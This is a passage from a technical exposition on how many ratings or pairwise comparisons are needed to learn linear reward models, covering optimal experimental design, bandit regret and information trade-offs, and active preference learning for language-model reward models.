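that is, the largest ratio of variance to squared gap under the best possible allocation. Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, derive a lower bound from ψ for every algorithm that finds the best action with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem. With Gaussian noise, its expected number of queries is at least

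2σ²ψ log(1/(2.4δ)).

Fiez and colleagues take σ = 1 and omit the factor of 2, so their bound is weaker but still correct. A learner that knew the ideal allocation could succeed with 2σ²ψ log(K/δ) queries, apart from rounding.

The earlier example with θ = (1, 0) and the actions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.99, 0.02) shows that ψ can be small even when a gap is small. The first action's reward is only 0.01 higher than the third's. If their rewards were unrelated, telling them apart with 95% confidence would take at least 170,000 queries. But with linear rewards, the third action is better only if θ₂ is more than half of θ₁. The ideal allocation uses a third of the queries on the first action and two thirds on the second, whose reward is zero. ψ is then 9, so the lower bound is 38 queries, and about 74 are enough under the ideal allocation.

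Soare and colleagues prove that ψ is at most 4d divided by the square of the smallest gap. In this example that limit is 80,000, almost 9,000 times the true value. The limit is much closer in other problems, such as one with 100 orthogonal actions where one action beats all the others by 0.1. There, ψ is about 12,000 and the limit is 40,000. The lower bound for that problem is about 51,000 queries.

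The ideal allocation depends on θ, which the learner doesn't know. Fiez and colleagues construct problems on which any allocation fixed in advance needs about d times as many queries as the ideal one. Their algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it chooses queries to measure the differences between the remaining actions, discards any action that is clearly worse than another, and then halves the gap it tries to detect. Its total number of queries matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

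Dividing the work into rounds also keeps the confidence intervals narrow. In each round, the algorithm chooses all its queries before it sees any new ratings, then fits θ̂ to that round's ratings alone. Soare and colleagues point out that the intervals are wider by a factor of about √d when queries depend on earlier ratings. Working in rounds avoids this extra factor, which would multiply N by d.

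The counts for the running example, with δ = 0.05 where a confidence level matters, are:

| What has to be accurate | Number of queries | d = 100, ε = 0.1, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for the queried actions, on average | σ²d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Predictions for K = 1,000 listed actions (G-optimal design) | 2σ²d log(2K/δ)/ε² | about 210,000 |
| Predictions in every direction | σ²d²/ε² | 1,000,000 |
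| The identity of the best action | at least 2σ²ψ log(1/(2.4δ)) | about 51,000 for 100 orthogonal actions with gaps of 0.1 |

The first three rows give the number of queries sufficient for least squares with suitable queries, while the last row gives a lower bound for every algorithm. The last row has no tolerance ε, so near-ties between responses can make it arbitrarily large, and the other rows are therefore more useful for language models.

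### Low average error and bad choices

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out ratings from the same source as the training data, which measures the average error in the first row. Users' experience depends on the responses that the model scores highest, and these can be exactly the ones it scores wrongly.

In the toy example, 98% of the queries are on C and 1% each are on A and B. After 200 ratings, the average error is about 0.1, and a test set with the same proportions would show about the same error. But the estimated difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the true difference. If a later prompt allows only A or B, the reward model ranks the worse one higher about 16% of the time.

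An optimiser that searches a large set of actions makes this worse, because the actions with the highest predicted rewards tend to be ones whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose that d = 100, σ = 1, θ has length 0.3, and the learner has spread 10,000 queries evenly across all directions, so that its average error is 0.1. The action in the unit ball with the highest predicted reward then has a predicted reward of about 1.04 and a true reward of about 0.09, while the best action earns 0.3. The prediction error for the chosen action is about 0.95, nearly ten times the average error. This factor is about √d, because only a small part of the error in θ̂ lies along each queried action, but most of it lies along the action the optimiser selects.

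For a linear model, the relation between the two kinds of error is simple. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the prediction error for any action x is at most

√(x'Λ⁻¹x) × (root-mean-square error on the queried actions).

If only a small share q of the queries contain information about some direction, the first factor can be as large as 1/√q. So no single average error is low enough to be safe for every distribution of queries, although one exists for any given distribution that spans the feature space. Under a G-optimal design, the first factor is at most √d for every action in the set, so the developer has to reduce the average error to ε/√d instead of ε. Substituting ε/√d for ε in σ²d/ε² gives σ²d²/ε², the number of queries needed for accuracy in every direction.

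The mismatch is larger still when the queried actions and the eventual choices come from different sets. Fiez and colleagues give the example of a bookseller who asks customers about best-sellers in order to recommend obscure titles. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem limits x'Λ⁻¹x to d only for actions available as queries, and for other actions the value can be much higher. The same problem arises for a reward model when people rate responses from an early version of a language model and training then pushes the model towards responses that the early version would hardly ever have written. More ratings of the early version's responses would help only slowly. A few ratings of the new responses could help much more, because they add information in the directions the optimiser has started to use.

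### An embedding with 4,096 features

For an embedding with d = 4,096, and still with ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the formulas give about 410,000 queries for a low average error, 8.7 million for a low error on 1,000 listed actions, and 1.7 billion for a low error in every direction. Scheid and colleagues say preference datasets usually contain roughly 1,000 to 100,000 labelled pairs. The smallest of the three query counts is about four times the upper end of that range, and the largest is about 17,000 times the upper end.

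With 100,000 ratings spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, the estimate in each direction would be off by about 0.2 on average. If θ has length 1, the error vector θ̂ − θ would be about 13 times as long. The action in the unit ball with the highest estimated reward would earn about 0.08, compared with 1 for the best action.

These numbers are only loosely comparable. The range from Scheid and colleagues dates from 2024 and counts comparisons, each of which usually contains less information than a rating with σ = 1. The counts are also sensitive to the choice of ε and σ, since N scales with (σ/ε)². With ε = 0.5, all the counts above are 25 times smaller, and low average error takes only about 16,000 queries.

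The counts also fall if the features have a lower rank. With rank 200, low average error takes 20,000 queries and low error in every direction takes 4 million. A deployed system may choose among a few dozen responses to each prompt instead of searching the whole unit ball, so the developer may not need low error in every direction.

These figures are estimates for least squares, and other methods might need fewer queries. The strongest of the lower bounds above, σ²d²/(16,384ε²), comes to about 100,000 queries for d = 4,096. It applies to noisy ratings on the unit ball, with a θ of length 0.8 chosen to be difficult for the algorithm. Present datasets are therefore far too small for least squares with evenly spread queries to be accurate in every direction, but the theorems don't prove that they are too small for every method.

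## What data from a low-regret system reveal about the reward

A deployed assistant or recommender can collect far more ratings than a labelling budget could buy. But a system designed to keep regret low mostly repeats actions that have already earned high rewards, rather than spreading its queries evenly over the feature space. A million logged ratings can therefore contain much less information about θ than a million queries chosen to estimate it.

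### Low regret and the best action

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz proved in 2011 that the smaller a learner's cumulative regret is, the larger its simple regret must be on some problem. Two unrelated actions are enough to see why. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the first action has mean reward 0 and the second has mean −Δ. In a rival problem, the second action has mean +Δ instead. A learner with regret R on the original problem queries the second action R/Δ times on average, and each of those queries adds (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ² to the KL divergence. The total is 2ΔR. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the learner's simple regret on at least one of the two problems is then at least

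(Δ/4) · e^(−2ΔR).

If R is of order log T, this is a power of 1/T. *Exploration in Linear Bandits with Rich Action Sets* (Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with learners built to identify the best action, whose simple regret falls exponentially in T but whose cumulative regret grows in proportion to T.

In practice, low regret conflicts only mildly with finding the best action. With Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, a learner with the lowest possible long-run regret queries the second action about 2,800 times. The estimated gap between the two actions is then typically 5.3 standard deviations from zero. An even split would raise that to 50, but 5.3 is already enough to tell which action is better. The conflict is more serious for estimating the rewards of actions that the system avoids.

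In the toy example, the learner with the lowest possible long-run regret queries A only 2 log T times, or 28 times in a million rounds, and plays C in nearly all the others. Its estimate of C's reward is accurate to within about 0.001, but its estimate of A's reward is accurate only to within about 0.19. Ten times as many rounds would add only about five queries of A. Halving the error in the estimate of A's reward would require quadrupling log T, which means going from a million rounds to 10²⁴.

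The smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix V measures the information in the direction that the learner has covered least. Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that, for a finite set of actions that spans the feature space, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected V grows at least in proportion to log T for every consistent learner. The toy example shows that this eigenvalue need not grow any faster. Many real systems explore more than this minimum, but low regret alone doesn't guarantee that they do.

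### Why curved sets force more exploration

When the action set is a sphere, the best action changes whenever the direction of θ changes, so a learner must keep refining its estimate of θ to achieve low regret. Banerjee and colleagues show that if regret is of order √T, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected design matrix must grow at least like √T, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem covers ellipsoids and any surface that coincides with an ellipsoid near the best action.

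The argument is simplest when the action set is the unit sphere, ‖θ‖ = 1, and the noise has variance 1. Suppose the learner's regret over T rounds is at most R, both for θ and for nearby parameters. On average, at most a quarter of its actions can lose more than 4R/T each, so at least three quarters lie within an angle of about √(8R/T) of θ.

Now move θ by a distance α in the direction that the learner has covered least. This direction is nearly at right angles to θ, because the learner plays close to θ most of the time. Once α reaches about √(32R/T), the near-optimal actions for the old and new parameters no longer overlap. The learner therefore plays near the old θ in at least three quarters of the rounds if the old θ is true, and in at most one quarter if the new one is. Such different behaviour requires a KL divergence of at least 0.55 between the two problems. Since the divergence is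 α²/2 times the information in the chosen direction,

information ≥ 0.034 · T/R.

If R is proportional to √T, this bound is too. The condition on nearby parameters is necessary because a learner that always played the best action for one particular θ would have no regret at that θ but would learn nothing about the other directions.

Regret also puts an upper limit on the information. On this sphere, as noted earlier, a learner gains at most 2 units of information at right angles to the best action per unit of regret. With R = 2,000 after a million rounds, the information in each such direction is therefore between 17 and 4,000. Both limits grow like √T if regret does.

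The standard error in a direction is one over the square root of the information, so it falls like T^(−1/4). Halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times under an even design.

In the earlier case with d = 100 and a million rounds, the learner that explores each axis and then commits to one action had regret of about 130,000, compared with about a million for an even design. But its standard error in most directions was about 0.038, about 4 times the even design's 0.01. After 100 million rounds, its error would be about 12 times the even design's.

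Banerjee and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling on spheres in 3, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. In all four, the information in the least-covered direction eventually grew slightly faster than √T, which they attribute to logarithmic factors in the algorithm's regret.

Their theorem concerns the expected design matrix, so an algorithm could satisfy it by exploring thoroughly in some runs and hardly at all in others. For their applications, such as grouping users with similar preferences without dedicated exploration, they assume that the √T growth also holds with high probability. *Tangential Randomization in Linear Bandits (TRAiL)* proves this for one algorithm, which in round t takes the action that looks best and shifts it sideways by a random amount with variance proportional to 1/√t. On a curved surface, the reward lost to a small sideways shift is proportional to the square of the shift,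 so the total information gained and the total reward lost are both of order √T.

### The trade-off at other rates

The *TRAiL* paper also gives a trade-off for other rates of regret. If regret grows like T^a, the information in the least-covered direction must grow at least like T^(1−a). The result holds for large T and on average over a prior for θ, so it doesn't exclude a few parameters for which the data are worse. It requires a smooth, strongly curved set of actions and a θ of bounded length that stays away from zero. The best action must also respond smoothly to changes in θ, and the noise density must be smooth enough to have finite Fisher information. (The proof treats particular directions at right angles to the best action. In more than two dimensions, its step from these to the least-covered direction is informal.)

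Information in directions perpendicular to the best action can't grow faster than regret, so regret of order √T determines its growth rate, which is also √T. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 units after a million rounds. If regret is of order T^(3/4), the information could be anywhere from 32 to 32,000 units. High regret isn't evidence that a log contains good data, because the learner may have explored a lot or may have followed a bad estimate for a long time.

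The growth rate can also take a long time to appear. On a square with slightly rounded corners (the l₁₀ ball in two dimensions), Banerjee and colleagues found that information grew only like T^0.4 within 5,000 rounds. When a corner is almost sharp, large changes in θ hardly move the best action, so a crude estimate of θ is enough at first. The *TRAiL* paper repeats the experiment with Thompson sampling over 100,000 rounds. A fit to the whole run gave an exponent of about 0.37, but a fit to the last part gave 0.49. A developer who measured information early could therefore underestimate how fast it will grow.

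### When the prompts do the exploring

*A Reduction from Linear Contextual Bandits Lower Bounds to Estimations Lower Bounds* (He, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that every low-regret algorithm yields an accurate estimate of θ. In the paper's basic setting, the learner sees two actions with random features in each round. Let z be the first action's feature vector minus the second's. The first action is better exactly when ⟨z, θ⟩ is positive, so the learner's task is to classify z correctly.

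For any algorithm, He and colleagues take the vector that best predicts its choices by this rule. If the algorithm usually chooses well, that vector must point in nearly the same direction as θ. When z has a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, they prove that the expected loss per round is at least a constant times the squared error in the vector's direction times the typical size of a reward difference. For example, if Σ is the identity matrix and θ has length 1, a policy that follows an estimate at an angle of β radians to θ loses about 0.2β² per round. A loss of 0.01 per round therefore corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees.

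This reduction lets He and colleagues turn known limits on estimation into lower bounds on regret. In one construction, θ consists of pairs of coordinates of length r, and each round tests one pair. The loss in round t is then at least of order

min(r, d/(rt)).

With r = √(d/T), the sum over T rounds is of order √(dT), the familiar worst-case rate for two actions. With r = 1, the sum is of order d log(T/d). The method also works when the algorithm must keep individual ratings private, because limits on private estimation can replace the usual limits on estimation.

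When r = 1, a loss of order d/t corresponds to a squared error of order d/t, so the error of an algorithm that attains this rate falls like 1/√t, as it does under an even design. The algorithm can have low regret and still collect good data because the varied prompts lead to ratings in every direction. Banerjee and colleagues describe a similar difference for estimates of the length of θ. On a fixed curved set, doubling the data divides the error by about 2^(1/4). Earlier work obtained about 2^(1/2), but only by assuming that the contexts vary in all directions.

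He and colleagues guarantee accuracy weighted by Σ, so the guarantee applies to the kinds of choices the system has faced. Suppose θ = (1, 1), and the difference between the two responses to each prompt has a standard deviation of 1 in correctness but only 0.01 in brevity. A policy that ignores brevity loses about 0.00002 in reward per round, or 20 over a million rounds. On new prompts whose responses differ only in brevity, it would do no better than chance.

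The toy example is an extreme case because the system never has to choose between A and B. The two groups of results are compatible because low regret guarantees accuracy only on the distribution of choices that produced it, which is not enough to identify θ, since that requires accuracy in every direction.

### Learning θ by watching a learner

If a system already knows the best action, a log of its actions without the ratings it received contains little information about θ. In the toy example, someone who sees only repeated plays of C can infer that both weights are positive, but not how large they are.

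A system that is still learning reveals more, because it drops bad actions sooner than mediocre ones. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) uses this to recover θ from a single run of phased elimination. Like the algorithm of Fiez and colleagues, phased elimination removes actions in rounds, called phases. At the end of each phase, it drops every action whose estimated reward is below the best by more than twice the current tolerance, and then halves the tolerance. The phase in which it drops an action therefore gives that action's gap to within a small factor.

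Suppose an observer of the toy example sees the algorithm drop B one phase before A. B's gap is then roughly twice A's. If the observer also knows that C's reward is 3, the two gaps must add up to 3, because A's and B's rewards add up to C's. The gaps are therefore about 1 and 2, which gives θ ≈ (2, 1).

In higher dimensions, Guha and colleagues select d actions that the algorithm dropped late, estimate their rewards in this way, and fit θ by least squares. The actions must point in sufficiently different directions. The method also requires the best action and its reward, the algorithm's settings, and a set of actions dense enough to contain suitable candidates. (Guha and colleagues say that one can relax the first requirement by using the most frequently played action and estimating rewards only up to a constant shift.)

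They prove that the relative error in θ falls at least as fast as

T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)),

where ω > 1 describes how flat the set of actions is around the best one. By the end, the tolerance is of order 1/√T, so the observer knows the late gaps to about that precision. But on a curved set, the actions that survive this long point in similar directions, and solving for θ magnifies the error. On a sphere, an action with gap g lies at an angle proportional to √g from the best one, which corresponds to ω = 2 and a rate of T^(−1/4). This is the same power of T as for someone who sees all the ratings of a learner with regret of order √T. For very flat sets, the rate approaches T^(−1/2). Guha and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(d/T), up to logarithms, on the error of any observer.

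In the simulations, the algorithm chose among 4,000 actions on the surface of one of three kinds of ball. With 6 to 8 dimensions, the observer's error fell roughly like T^(−0.41) to T^(−0.49), faster than the theory guarantees for a sphere, perhaps because 4,000 points in that many dimensions are too sparse to behave like a continuous surface. On the ordinary ball with d = 8, the observer's relative error was 0.28, compared with 1.14 for the algorithm's own final estimate. This comparison favours the observer, who knows the best action and its exact reward, while the algorithm's final estimate uses only ratings from the last phase, when the remaining actions are similar.

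Guha and colleagues also simulated recommendations using features and user preferences derived from published film and music ratings. As the number of features increased from 2 to 8, the observer's relative error rose from 0.29 to 0.50 for films and from 0.13 to 0.40 for music. An error of half the length of θ with only 8 features is a poor basis for a reward model, and language model embeddings have hundreds or thousands of features. The observer also needs to know the exact rule the system uses to drop actions, and someone observing human behaviour wouldn't know that rule.

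### When logs can replace queries

A log with ratings can replace deliberate queries if the reward model will score the same kinds of choices that the system faced. It can also replace them for other kinds of choices if the prompts vary enough for the best responses to span the feature space, since the log then covers every direction. With a fixed curved set of actions, a log is eventually enough too, but the error shrinks at the slower T^(−1/4) rate.

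A log is a poor substitute for deliberate queries if an optimiser will later search among responses that the system avoided. The developer can identify these responses in advance by their large prediction variance x'V⁻¹x. In the toy example, estimating A's reward to within 0.1 takes about 100 ratings of A. The log of a million rounds contains 28, so the developer would need 72 deliberate queries. Without these queries, the system would need about 5 × 10²¹ rounds to collect 100 ratings, since it collects only 2 log T ratings of A in T rounds.

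## Learning from comparisons instead of ratings

So far, each query has returned a number. But developers usually show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, because most people find that easier than giving a score. Each comparison has only two possible answers, and how much the answer reveals about θ depends on θ itself.

### How much a comparison reveals

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater prefers response x to response x' with probability μ(⟨θ, z⟩). Here z = x − x' is the difference between their feature vectors, and μ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. In the toy example, C's reward is 1 higher than A's, so raters prefer C to A 73% of the time. C's reward is 2 higher than B's, so raters prefer C to B 88% of the time.

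The model depends only on the differences between feature vectors. A feature that has the same value for every response to a prompt, such as the length of the prompt, cancels out, so the developer cannot learn its weight from any number of comparisons. This does not matter if the reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt.

The model also has no separate noise level σ. A reward difference of 1 always means that raters prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and if raters disagree more often, θ is shorter. A simple regret of 0.1 means that raters would prefer the best response to the recommended one 52.5% of the time.

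When the reward difference is u, one comparison gives μ'(u) = μ(u)(1 − μ(u)) units of information about u, which is the slope of the logistic function at u. A noisy reading of u with variance σ² would give 1/σ² units, so we can convert each comparison into an equivalent reading:

| Reward difference | Raters who prefer the better response | Information | Equivalent noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
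| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

Rating two responses separately with σ = 1 takes two queries and estimates their difference with variance 2. Two comparisons of equally good responses give the same variance, so near a tie, comparisons are as informative about differences as these ratings, and they are never more informative. Zhao and Jun (2026) show in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that if two hypotheses imply reward differences u and v, one comparison adds at most (u − v)²/8 to the KL divergence between them, the same amount as a Gaussian measurement of the difference with variance 4.

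Comparisons with a large reward difference reveal little because nearly everyone gives the same answer. At a difference of 5, about one rater in 150 disagrees with the rest. Until the developer sees some disagreement, the data show that the difference is large but not whether it is 5 or 8.

The curvature constant κ is the inverse of the smallest slope over all possible comparisons, or in other words the largest equivalent variance. If rewards lie between −S and S, differences can be as large as 2S, and

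κ = e^(2S) + 2 + e^(−2S).

This is about 10 for S = 1 and 57 for S = 2. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that it is above 22,000 for S = 5.

Comparing nearly tied responses reveals little about θ if the responses are almost identical, because z is then close to zero. Suppose two responses in the toy example differ only in correctness, by s units. Their reward difference is 2s, and the comparison gives s²μ'(2s) units of information about θ₁, which is 0.0025 for s = 0.1, 0.11 for s = 1.2 and 0.001 for s = 5. In any given direction of feature space, the most informative comparison has a reward difference of about 2.4, at which 92% of raters prefer the same response. The ideal comparison over all directions would be between two responses with very different features but similar rewards.

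With comparisons, the design matrix V gives way to

H = Σ μ'(⟨θ, z⟩) zz',

where the sum runs over the comparisons. When there are many comparisons, the variance of an estimated reward difference is about z'H⁻¹z. If the developer collects n comparisons of each of the three pairs in the toy example, the estimated difference between A and B has a variance of about 3.8/n, whereas n ratings of each response gave 2/n. For ratings, the developer could compute the uncertainty before collecting any data. H contains the slopes, so the developer needs at least a rough idea of θ first.

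### Choosing all the pairs in advance

Scheid and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the pairs without using the slopes. They list the difference z between every two responses to the same prompt, compute a G-optimal design over these differences, and send the selected pairs to raters in one batch. They then fit θ by maximum likelihood and recommend the response with the highest predicted reward for each prompt.

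Their guarantee assumes that θ and all feature vectors have length at most 1. For any prompt, the loss is at most the error in the predicted difference between the best response and the recommended one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√((θ̂ − θ)'V(θ̂ − θ)) · √(z'V⁻¹z),

with V = Σ zz'. After N comparisons, the G-optimal design keeps the second factor to about √(d/N). The first factor would be of order √d for ratings, up to logarithms, and for comparisons the proof multiplies it by the inverse of the smallest slope. Because reward differences are at most 2 here, the slope is at least 0.1 and this costs only a factor of 10. The simple regret is therefore at most of order d/√N, up to a logarithm.

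The constants are very large. With d = 100, the theorem guarantees an expected simple regret of 0.1 only after about 19 billion comparisons. If reward differences could be as large as 10, the factor would rise from 10 to 22,000, and the same proof would require millions of times as many comparisons.

By a rough but more realistic estimate, the developer would need between 850,000 and 2 million comparisons to keep the loss below 0.1 with 95% confidence when there are 1,000 candidate responses. The range arises because, for large N, the variance of each predicted difference is between about 4d/N and 9.5d/N, depending on how close the comparisons are to ties. The low end equals the number of ratings calculated earlier for σ = 1.

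#### The lower bound

Scheid and colleagues also prove that for d ≥ 16 and N ≥ d², every method has a simple regret of at least

d·e⁻⁵/(4√N)

on some problem. Their proof is another version of the argument with unknown signs. The available responses form a small hypercube, with every coordinate between −1/√d and 1/√d, and each coordinate of θ is either √(d/N) or −√(d/N). If the recommended response has the wrong sign in one coordinate, it loses at least 1/√N.

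Flipping the sign of one coordinate of θ changes the reward difference in any comparison by at most 4/√N. Scheid and colleagues conclude from this that N comparisons add at most 5 to the KL divergence. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then implies that the learner gets each sign wrong with probability at least e⁻⁵/4 on average. Summing over the d coordinates gives the bound. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner chooses its pairs, so it also applies to learners that adapt to earlier answers.

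Solving for N gives a lower bound of d²/(352,000ε²) comparisons for a simple regret of ε. The theorem assumes N ≥ d², so this bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.002. The proof also has a small gap, because its upper bound of 5 on the KL divergence assumes that no comparison is too one-sided, which the proof guarantees only when N is at least about 4.3d².

The inequality from Zhao and Jun closes this gap and improves the constant. Each comparison adds at most (4/√N)²/8 = 2/N to the KL divergence, so the total is at most 2 instead of 5. If we also make the coordinates of θ half as large, the total falls to ½, and the simple regret is at least 0.076 d/√N for every N ≥ d²/4. The query count becomes

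N ≥ d²/(174ε²)

for any ε up to 0.15. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 5,700 comparisons.

For an embedding with d = 4,096, the same formula gives about 9.6 million comparisons, almost 100 times the upper end of the usual range for preference datasets. The lower bounds for ratings on the unit ball had constants too small to give a number this large. But this figure is for the worst case, in which the possible responses include every combination of signs in 4,096 independent features and θ is as hard to learn as possible.

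#### Prompts that arrive one at a time

Scheid and colleagues' method needs the full list of prompts before it selects any pairs. They prove that no method can guarantee convergence if an adversary supplies the prompts one by one and the learner must choose a pair for each prompt as it arrives.

Their example has two features, and θ is either (0, 1) or (0, −1). Every prompt except the last offers the responses (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are equally good under both values of θ, so each answer is a coin flip. Such ties give the maximum information about θ₁, but the learner needs θ₂. The last prompt offers (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the learner gets one comparison between them before it recommends one. That comparison favors the worse response 12% of the time, and recommending the worse response loses 2. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.24 for one of the two values of θ, however many prompts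 came before.

The adversary doesn't have to react to the learner, since the order of the prompts is fixed from the start. A developer with the whole list could ask about the last prompt many times.

### Regret when every choice is a pair

An assistant that shows users two responses and asks which they prefer faces a dueling bandit problem. Its regret in each round is the average of the two responses' gaps, so it is zero only when both responses are best.

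According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, Saha (2021) and Bengs and colleagues (2022) both proved regret bounds of order κd√T for linear rewards, up to logarithmic factors. Saha's algorithm keeps a set of responses that could still be the best and compares the most informative pair among them. The algorithm of Bengs and colleagues picks the response that looks best and then a strong competitor. A Thompson sampling method from Li and colleagues (2024) has a bound of the same order.

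With rewards between −5 and 5, the factor κ makes these guarantees almost useless. No learner can lose more than 10 per round, so total regret is at most 10T. For d = 100, ignoring constants, κd√T is smaller than 10T only after about 49 billion rounds. Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order d√T, without κ, so it was unclear whether the factor κ was unavoidable.

It probably isn't, because κ describes the most one-sided comparison possible, while a learner with low regret mostly compares responses that are both close to the best. Their rewards are similar, so the slope is close to ¼.

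Ben Yahmed and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, GINOP, which chooses both responses together. It maximises the sum of their estimated rewards plus a bonus, which is the largest disagreement about their reward difference among all reward functions that fit the data. A response compared with itself gets no bonus, which favours choosing two different ones. They show that the regret in each round is at most the bonus of the chosen pair, so, as with the confidence-ellipsoid algorithm, regret can be large only when the learner is uncertain about its choice.

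The rest of the proof uses the fact that a comparison can be one-sided only if at least one of the two responses is worse than the best. The learner pays for low slopes with regret, so if its total regret R is small, it can't have made many one-sided comparisons. Up to constants and logarithms, this leads to

R ≤ 2d√T + √(κd³R),

and solving for R gives a bound of order d√T + κd³. The factor of 2 comes from the equivalent standard deviation at a tie.

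On this basis, Ben Yahmed and colleagues say that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as learning from direct rewards. This is correct for the growth rate once T is large enough, but until then the term κd³ dominates. For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, it dominates until T reaches about 2 billion if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about 10¹⁶ if they lie between −5 and 5. When κ is large, the new bound is lower than the old κd√T only once T exceeds about d⁴, which is 100 million for d = 100.

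The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the actual early regret may be much smaller than κd³. Ben Yahmed and colleagues compared GINOP with the three earlier algorithms on problems with d = 10, 30 responses and 2,000 rounds, averaging over 20 runs. GINOP had the lowest regret, which they take as support for their theory. But 2,000 rounds is below d⁴ = 10,000, where the new guarantee is weaker than the old ones. The result is therefore better evidence that GINOP works well than that the bound explains its performance.

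### Putting every listed pair in the right order

Zhao and Jun object to simple regret because a reward model with low simple regret can still misrank all the responses below the best one. They instead require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model correctly predicts the preferred response for every pair in a list.

For this standard, the width of a confidence interval matters less than whether it contains zero. If the estimated difference between two responses is 3 ± 2, the developer already knows which is better. An estimate of 0.1 ± 0.5 is four times as precise but leaves the order open. A G-optimal design considers only the widths and would spend more effort on the first pair. Zhao and Jun instead measure the difficulty of the problem by

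ρ = min over π of max over listed z of z'H⁻¹z/⟨θ, z⟩²,

where π(z) is the share of comparisons spent on pair z, and H = Σ π(z)μ'(⟨θ, z⟩)zz' is the information per comparison. Like ψ, the corresponding quantity for finding the best action, ρ is a ratio of variance to squared gap under the best possible allocation. But it includes the slopes, and the gaps are those of the listed pairs instead of each action's gap to the best one.

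Zhao and Jun prove that every method that meets the standard on all problems needs, on average, at least

(8ρ/κ) log(1/(2.4δ))

comparisons, where κ is computed from the largest reward difference on the list. The proof looks for the rival parameter that is hardest to tell apart from θ and reverses the order of one pair. If all the differences are small, κ is close to 4 and the bound is close to 2ρ log(1/(2.4δ)), the same form as the lower bound for finding the best action. If the largest difference is 5, the bound is about 38 times weaker for the same ρ.

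Suppose the list contains 100 pairs, and z for the i-th pair is the unit vector e_i. The reward difference is 1 for the first 99 pairs and 0.1 for the last. With 95% confidence, ordering the last pair takes at least 1,700 comparisons, but each of the others needs only about 19. A learner that knew θ could aim for a total of about 3,600. A learner that spreads its comparisons evenly needs at least 170,000, because every pair gets as many as the last one. Zhao and Jun find more generally that if one pair has a small difference g and the others have differences of 1, an algorithm based on G-optimality needs on the order of d/g² comparisons, while a targeted one needs d + 1/g², up to logarithms.

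Nearly half of the 3,600 comparisons go to a pair on which raters are split 52.5% to 47.5%. If the two rewards differed by 0.01 instead of 0.1, that pair alone would need about 170,000 comparisons. As in the search for the single best action, near-ties can make the count very large even though they hardly affect the reward.

#### An algorithm and its warm-up

Since the learner doesn't know θ, Zhao and Jun's algorithm begins with a warm-up phase using a G-optimal design. It then works in rounds, like the algorithm of Fiez and colleagues, and removes pairs once their order is clear. Finally, it repeats all the comparisons from these rounds to get new labels and fits the final model to those, so the choice of comparisons is independent of the labels in the fit.

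The total number of comparisons is at most of order ρ + κd², up to logarithms. Zhao and Jun describe the ρ term as near-optimal because it matches the lower bound up to logarithms and a factor that depends on κ. The ρ term is at most κd/g², where g is the smallest reward difference on the list. Ignoring constants, it can exceed κd² only if g is below 1/√d, which is 0.1 for d = 100. For larger g, most of the bound comes from the κd² term, which covers the warm-up and similar overheads. Zhao and Jun have no matching lower bound for that term.

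They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which always queries the pair whose confidence interval extends furthest past zero on its shorter side. This distance is the interval's half-width minus the size of the estimated difference, so the rule favours pairs that are both uncertain and close to a tie.

#### The experiments

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless preference dataset. They kept the embeddings of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, fixed and trained only a linear head, so the set-up is close to the theory. The learner requested labels in batches of 50, and Zhao and Jun averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. A D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix, did well early on but then improved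 slowly. Always choosing the pair closest to a tie started poorly but then improved quickly.

In a second test, each trained model selected the best of 8 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the selections. The greedy rule did better on average than all five alternatives, but some confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage was smallest over the D-optimal design. The dataset has only one fixed label per pair, so these experiments can't test the effect of asking about the same pair repeatedly, which the theory allows.

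Zhao and Jun tested the algorithm with rounds on artificial data with 100 pairs and d = 15. Sixty pairs were easy, with reward differences between 0.61 and 1. The other forty had feature differences of length 0.15 and reward differences between about 0.045 and 0.09. At both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the algorithm had settled the order of more pairs than any of the five alternatives, according to an approximate confidence test. Choosing the pair closest to a tie did much worse than every other method. It used most of its labels on the hard pairs, which all lie in the same small part of feature space and give little information per comparison because their feature differences are so short.

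The version in this experiment used 75 labels for its warm-up, while the version in the theorem would need more than 6 million for the same problem with δ = 0.05. As with the guarantee of Scheid and colleagues, the proven count is far larger than the method seems to need in practice.

### Recovering every compatible reward

In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) set the even more demanding goal of finding all the reward functions that would produce the same preferences as the true one over every possible comparison, including those involving situations that a well-trained system would rarely visit. Such a reward function could be reused when the environment changes.

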